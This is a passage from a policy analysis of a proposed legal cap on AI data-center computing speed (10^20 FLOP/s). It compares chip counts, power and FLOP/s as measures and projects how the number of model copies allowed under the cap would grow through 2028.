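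An inspector couldn't check a token limit by counting chips either. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* calls measurements of chip performance a snapshot for a given model, scale and platform. Nvidia's *数据中心深度学习产品性能中心* reports that GB300 output on DeepSeek R1 rose by up to 2.7 times in six months, mostly because of software. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceMAX* explains that its benchmark runs every night because new versions of such software can come out days apart. The regulator would have to rely on the provider's logs or monitor the traffic leaving the site, but monitoring traffic would miss the tokens that agents exchange inside the site.

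Counting chips is the simplest method, but the worst measure of what they can do. A limit of 101,000 chips would allow a site of Rubins to run at four times the cap's speed at 16 bits, or about 18 times at 8 bits. Chipmakers could also combine several processors in one package and call it one chip. A regulator could correct for this by weighting each chip model, but the obvious weight is its rated speed, which would turn the rule back into a cap on FLOP/s.

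A data center's power draw includes the electricity used for arithmetic, memory and links, and inspectors can estimate it from outside the site. But how much serving capacity a megawatt provides depends heavily on the age of the chips. In the AA-AgentPerf results, GB300s supported 61,400 agents per megawatt and H200s supported 2,600, so the same power limit would allow almost 24 times as many agents on GB300s. The limit would also penalize owners of older chips.

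### The case for FLOP/s

FLOP/s is practical for a regulator because it can be calculated from a list of chips and their specification sheets, without seeing the model, the prompts or the provider's software. Epoch AI's index requires assumptions about the model and workload, and the AgentPerf results suggest that different assumptions could change the ratio between two chips' scores by a factor of five. Each time a developer changed its models, it could dispute a legal limit based on the index.

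A cap on FLOP/s also limits training, which caps on the alternative measures don't reliably do. A site at the cap needs at least 116 days to reach Aguirre's limit on training, however good its software is. A site of H20s at the cap has far more memory bandwidth than a site of H100s at the cap, but it trains no faster when arithmetic is the bottleneck.

FLOP/s suits Aguirre's purpose of limiting single systems better than it suits counting users. The memory problem weakens this defense only partly, but it does so for the systems that worry him most, large groups of agents with long contexts. Their number varies tenfold between sites with equal FLOP/s.

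A second limit, on memory, could reduce the gap. MIRI's draft treaty has thresholds for both computing capacity and memory. For Aguirre's cap, the matching limit would be about 8 petabytes, the total memory of 101,000 H100s. It would cut the number of H20s allowed from 676,000 to 84,000 and the number of GB300s from 40,000 to 28,000. By Epoch AI's index, those 28,000 GB300s could still run about seven times as many agents as the 101,000 H100s.

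## How quickly does a fixed cap change its meaning?

A fixed cap of 10^20 FLOP/s equals a share of the world's AI hardware that shrinks by roughly 60% each year. Meanwhile, the number of copies the cap allows of a model as capable as today's models grows by a factor of at least 1.6 a year, and perhaps as much as 7. Hardware growth is fairly well known from sales data, but the growth in copies also depends on how fast software improves, and published estimates of that vary widely.

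### The cap's share of the world's hardware

The computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, which means it grows by a factor of about 3.3 each year. The newest record fits this trend. The largest site grew from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to 1,475,000 at the end of November 2026, doubling every 6.9 months.

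Known plans fall somewhat short of the trend. Meta's Hyperion, the largest site in Epoch AI's June 2026 data, is planned to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028, when the trend would give about 5.3 million. Hyperion would still have 73 times the capacity the cap allows under the 8-bit reading. Under the 16-bit reading, it would have 37 times the allowed capacity, or 17 times if Meta filled it with Rubin chips.

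Worldwide sales have grown more slowly than the largest site. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, which Epoch AI published on 29 October 2026, estimates that the capacity sold each quarter has multiplied by about 2.5 each year since 2024. Epoch AI's earlier figure was 3.3 times a year, but it covered sales from 2022 onward, including the rush to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. In the underlying data, Epoch AI estimates that chip makers sold about 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 and 530,000 in the last quarter of 2023, a roughly sixfold rise. The two figures are consistent, because one year of sixfold growth followed by two years at 2.5 times a year averages 3.3 times a year.

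The older figure probably also overstates growth a little, because its data includes Amazon, AMD and Huawei only from the start of 2024, when they made up a quarter of sales. For projections, 2.5 is the better figure, though it may already be too high. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Nvidia had not yet recorded any Rubin sales in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

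These rates are for new chips. The total stock roughly tripled in 2025 and grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Its growth should settle near 2.5 times a year if sales keep growing at that rate. The cap has shrunk faster relative to OpenAI's computing power, which grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI.

### Fewer and cheaper chips

Nvidia began selling the H100 in the third quarter of 2022 and started shipping Rubin in the third quarter of 2026. Over those four years, the speed of one chip rose about fourfold at 16 bits (1.4 times a year) and almost ninefold at 8 bits (1.7 times a year). The number of chips needed to reach the cap fell from 101,000 to 25,000 under the 16-bit reading, and from 50,500 to 5,700 under the 8-bit reading. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives a similar rate, 1.6 times a year, for the chips in leading AI supercomputers.

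Newer chips also cost more, so the price of a cap-sized cluster falls more slowly than the number of chips in it. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the speed of the leading machines grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and the cost of their hardware grew by a factor of 1.9. The cost of a given speed therefore fell by about 25% a year. Aguirre cites a study that found the cost of the same performance fell slightly faster, by about 30% a year.

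At 2025 prices, enough GB200 racks to reach the cap cost $1.4–1.9 billion under the 16-bit reading and $0.7–1.0 billion under the 8-bit reading. If prices fell by another 25% to 30% a year for three years, those costs would drop to $480–800 million and $240–420 million, respectively. Many more companies and governments could then afford such a cluster. Inspectors would also find it harder to spot because newer chips need less power. Under the 8-bit reading, a Rubin site at the cap may need as little as 14 MW, compared with about 70 MW for a site of H100s.

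Aguirre warns that as hardware improves, his system would "catch" smaller and smaller clusters, or even individual GPUs. If chips keep improving at the rates above, one GPU will not reach the cap of 10^20 FLOP/s until about 2042 at 8 bits and 2055 at 16 bits. However, a single rack of 72 Rubin GPUs already exceeds his reporting threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s at 8 bits, though not at 16.

### Gains in algorithmic efficiency

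Algorithmic efficiency describes how much computing a model needs to reach a given result. It can improve in training, where a developer uses fewer operations to make a model of a given ability, and in inference, where the finished model uses fewer operations on a given task. Only inference gains directly raise the number of copies that can run under the cap.

In another footnote, Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance on image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. The figure evidently concerns training, so it applies most directly to his limit on total computing. At that rate, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today would take 1.6 × 10^26 two years later, well below that limit.

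A training gain also makes inference cheaper if developers use it to build smaller models. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of training data. If a developer increases the data in proportion to the number of parameters, training compute grows with the square of model size:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens ∝ parameters²

Cutting training compute by a factor of 2.5 then shrinks both the model and the compute per output token by a factor of √2.5, or about 1.6. This is a cautious estimate for language models. It uses a rate from image recognition, and developers can shrink a model further by training it on more data or by having it imitate a larger one.

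Prices suggest much faster progress. According to Epoch AI, the price of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster for AI than for any earlier transformative technology. But prices also fall when chips get cheaper, when a provider uses its machines more fully or when it accepts a smaller profit. Adjusting only for cheaper chips, at 25% a year, reduces the slowest decline from a factor of 9 a year to about 7. A 900-fold annual decline can hardly continue for several years.

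Comparing Kimi K2.6 with GPT-5, which reached about the same level nine months earlier, gives a rough check on the estimates from prices and training. Kimi K2.6 has 32 billion active parameters. If GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion, the parameters needed per token fell by a factor of 1.8 to 20 per year. One pair of models is weak evidence, and Kimi K2.6 may need more tokens for the same task. Still, the range includes the factor of 7 derived from prices and starts just above the factor of 1.6 derived from training.

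Better serving software can raise output without changing the model. Nvidia, for example, reported a 2.7-fold gain for GB300s in six months. Such gains allow more streams under a cap on rated speed. Under a cap on operations performed, they do so only when the software eliminates unnecessary operations, because putting idle circuits to use adds to the count.

### Why capacity for agents grew faster than computing speed

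In the year to the second quarter of 2026, capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing grew 2.6-fold, according to Li's comparison, which Epoch AI published on 18 November 2026. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* gives a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1 for agents, which allows for uncertainty about how many chips of each type makers had sold. These figures come from the Inference Performance Index and cover only hardware, so any gains from better models are additional.

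Most of the gap comes from the switch to Blackwell. Because of its larger memory and fast links, Blackwell raised capacity for agents far more than it raised 8-bit speed. By mid-2026, B300s and GB300s provided about 47% of the world's capacity for agents, B200s and GB200s another 26%, and Google's TPU v7 about 14%.

The resulting 1.8-fold gain in agents per unit of 8-bit speed is unlikely to happen again soon. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier. That is less than the growth of the whole stock, and Epoch AI expects growth to slow.

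Rubin may even reverse the trend under the 8-bit reading, because its 8-bit speed rose by more than the number of agents it can run. Nvidia lists Rubin with up to 288 gigabytes of memory, about the same as a GB300, but Rubin can read that memory at 22 terabytes per second instead of 8. A site of Rubins at the cap would run about 37% fewer agents than a site of GB300s at the cap under the 8-bit reading, but about 38% more under the 16-bit reading.

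In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that computing speed was growing by a factor of 3.4 a year and memory speed by a factor of 4.1. It expected computing speed to become the long-run limit, so that the world's capacity to serve a fixed model would grow by a factor of about 3.4 a year for both short and long prompts. The later measurements show slower growth in computing speed and faster growth in capacity for agents. The disagreement may partly reflect different periods and workloads, but it is a reason not to extend either rate far into the future.

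### A projection to the end of 2028

The low case below assumes that chip makers keep selling 8 million H100-equivalents a quarter, the extrapolated figure for the third quarter of 2026, that no chip faster than Rubin arrives, and that the computing per stream falls by a factor of 1.6 a year. The high case assumes that sales grow by a factor of 2.5 a year, that chips improve as fast as they did between the H100 and Rubin, and that the computing per stream falls by a factor of 7 a year. Over two years, the drop in computing per stream multiplies the number of streams that a fixed amount of computing can run by 2.5 in the low case and 49 in the high case.

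| Quantity | Late 2026 | End of 2028, low | End of 2028, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold worldwide, H100-equivalents | 39 million | 110 million | 310 million |
| Cap as a share of the total, 16-bit | 1/390 | 1/710 to 1/1,100 | 1/1,600 to 1/3,100 |
| Cap as a share of the total, 8-bit | 1/780 | 1/2,200 | 1/6,100 |
| Newest Nvidia chips at the cap, 16-bit | 25,000 | 25,000 | 12,000 |
| Newest Nvidia chips at the cap, 8-bit | 5,700 | 5,700 | 1,900 |
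| Streams with 8,000-token prompts, 16-bit | 6.6 million | 16 million | 320 million |
| Streams with 8,000-token prompts, 8-bit | 3.3 million | 8 million | 160 million |
| Streams with 128,000-token prompts, 16-bit | 165,000 | 410,000 | 8.1 million |
| Streams with 128,000-token prompts, 8-bit | 83,000 | 210,000 | 4.1 million |

Each stream is a copy of a model as capable as Kimi K2.6, writing 35 tokens per second on the same mix of GB200s and GB300s as before. Keeping the hardware fixed separates progress in models from progress in chips. Under the 16-bit reading, the cap's share is given as a range because it depends on the mix of chips. The share is at the high end if all the new chips resemble Rubin, which is relatively slow at 16 bits, and at the low end if they run half as fast at 16 bits as at 8.

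The world total nearly triples even if sales stay at their 2026 rate, because that rate is already high relative to the existing stock. Errors in today's total matter less than the growth rate. If the total were off by a factor of 1.5, the high case would shift by only about five months.

The high figures for streams are much harder to believe. If all the compute savings came from smaller models, a model with about 650 million active parameters would have to match Kimi K2.6 by the end of 2028. In the low case, the model could have about 13 billion, which seems easily achievable. The true figure is probably nearer the low case, though fewer tokens per task or attention that takes less compute could add to the savings.

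### Larger models, longer contexts and more reasoning

Developers usually use efficiency gains to build more capable models, so the number of copies of the newest model that fit under the cap can fall even as the number of copies of a model with today's capability rises. For example, Kimi K3 has 2.8 times as many parameters as Kimi K2.6, by Nvidia's figure. If computing per token grew by the same factor, then with 8,000-token prompts the cap would allow 2.4 million streams of Kimi K3 under the 16-bit reading and 1.2 million under the 8-bit reading.

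Lengthening prompts from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens makes a larger difference, cutting the number of streams by a factor of 40. If the model were also the size of Kimi K3, about 59,000 streams would remain under the 16-bit reading and 30,000 under the 8-bit reading. The combined reduction is 112-fold, more than twice the 49-fold gain in the high case. Providers can recover part of this loss by reusing stored contexts. SemiAnalysis explains that long conversations fill the chips' fast memory, so providers have to move contexts to ordinary memory or solid-state drives, which takes careful software to do efficiently.

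If a model reasons longer and writes ten times as many tokens before it answers, the number of streams stays the same, but each stream completes a tenth as many tasks. Heavy users already need several streams each. Apple reportedly allows some of its software engineers up to $300 in tokens a day, which Epoch AI converts to about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. Writing that many takes about eight streams running all day and night. Epoch AI also finds that the number of tokens Google and other providers process has grown about tenfold a year, and it expects scarce capacity to push everyday users toward smaller models.

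None of this lowers the number of copies of today's model that a developer could run. The number of Kimi K2.6 agents with short prompts would still grow by at least the factor in the low case. The constant-capability figures are therefore the relevant ones for assessing what large numbers of systems with that ability could do. In practice, developers will probably use a permitted site to run fewer and larger copies.

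### Lowering the cap to keep pace

Aguirre expects this problem and made the cap adjustable. He says better algorithms may in time require a lower limit, or make the amount of computing "largely irrelevant". In that case, he would rely on rules based on risk or capability. He adds in his footnote on image recognition that if a gain of 2.5 times a year also held for the most capable systems, a computing limit "would not be a useful one for very long".

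To keep the same number of copies running at a given capability, a regulator would have to lower the cap as fast as each copy's computing needs fell. If those needs fall by a factor of g each year, the cap has to halve every 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln g months.

| Yearly fall in computing per copy | Time between halvings | Cap after two years | Gain over 3.5 years without revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 18 months | 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s | 5 times |
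| 2.5 times | 9 months | 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s | 25 times |
| 7 times | 4 months | 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s | 900 times |

The last column uses three and a half years, which is how long Aguirre says the EU's AI Act took from proposal to entry into force. If a legislature took that long to revise the cap, the number of permitted copies would grow at least fivefold between revisions. The law would therefore have to include a schedule for lowering the cap or let an agency set it. An agency that counted rated speed would also have to allow for changes in chip design, such as the 1.8-fold gain that came with Blackwell.

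It would be technically possible for an agency to change the cap often. One of the hardware controls Aguirre proposes is a meter that allows a small amount of inference and then requires new permission, so each renewal could set a lower speed limit. Deciding how far to lower it would be harder. The agency would need to know the least computing anyone needs to reach a given ability, and developers have good reasons to keep their most efficient methods secret. If the agency relied on published models, it would probably lower the cap too late.

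Repeated reductions would also change whom the law affects. At 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, the cap would equal 500 Rubin GPUs (about seven racks) under the 16-bit reading, or 114 (fewer than two racks) under the 8-bit reading. Aguirre's plan is "minimally invasive" partly because it governs only fairly large clusters. A limit of a few racks would cover ordinary corporate and university computing, and each reduction could force owners to split clusters that were legal a few months earlier.

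Aguirre's aim of preventing superintelligence points toward lowering the cap over time. A regulator who instead wanted to keep the cap at a constant share of the world's hardware would have to multiply it by about 2.5 each year, and one who wanted to keep it level with the largest site would have to multiply it by 3.3. If the computing needed per copy fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, a cap that grew with the world's hardware would allow more than six times as many copies of equal ability each year, compared with 2.5 times as many under a fixed cap.
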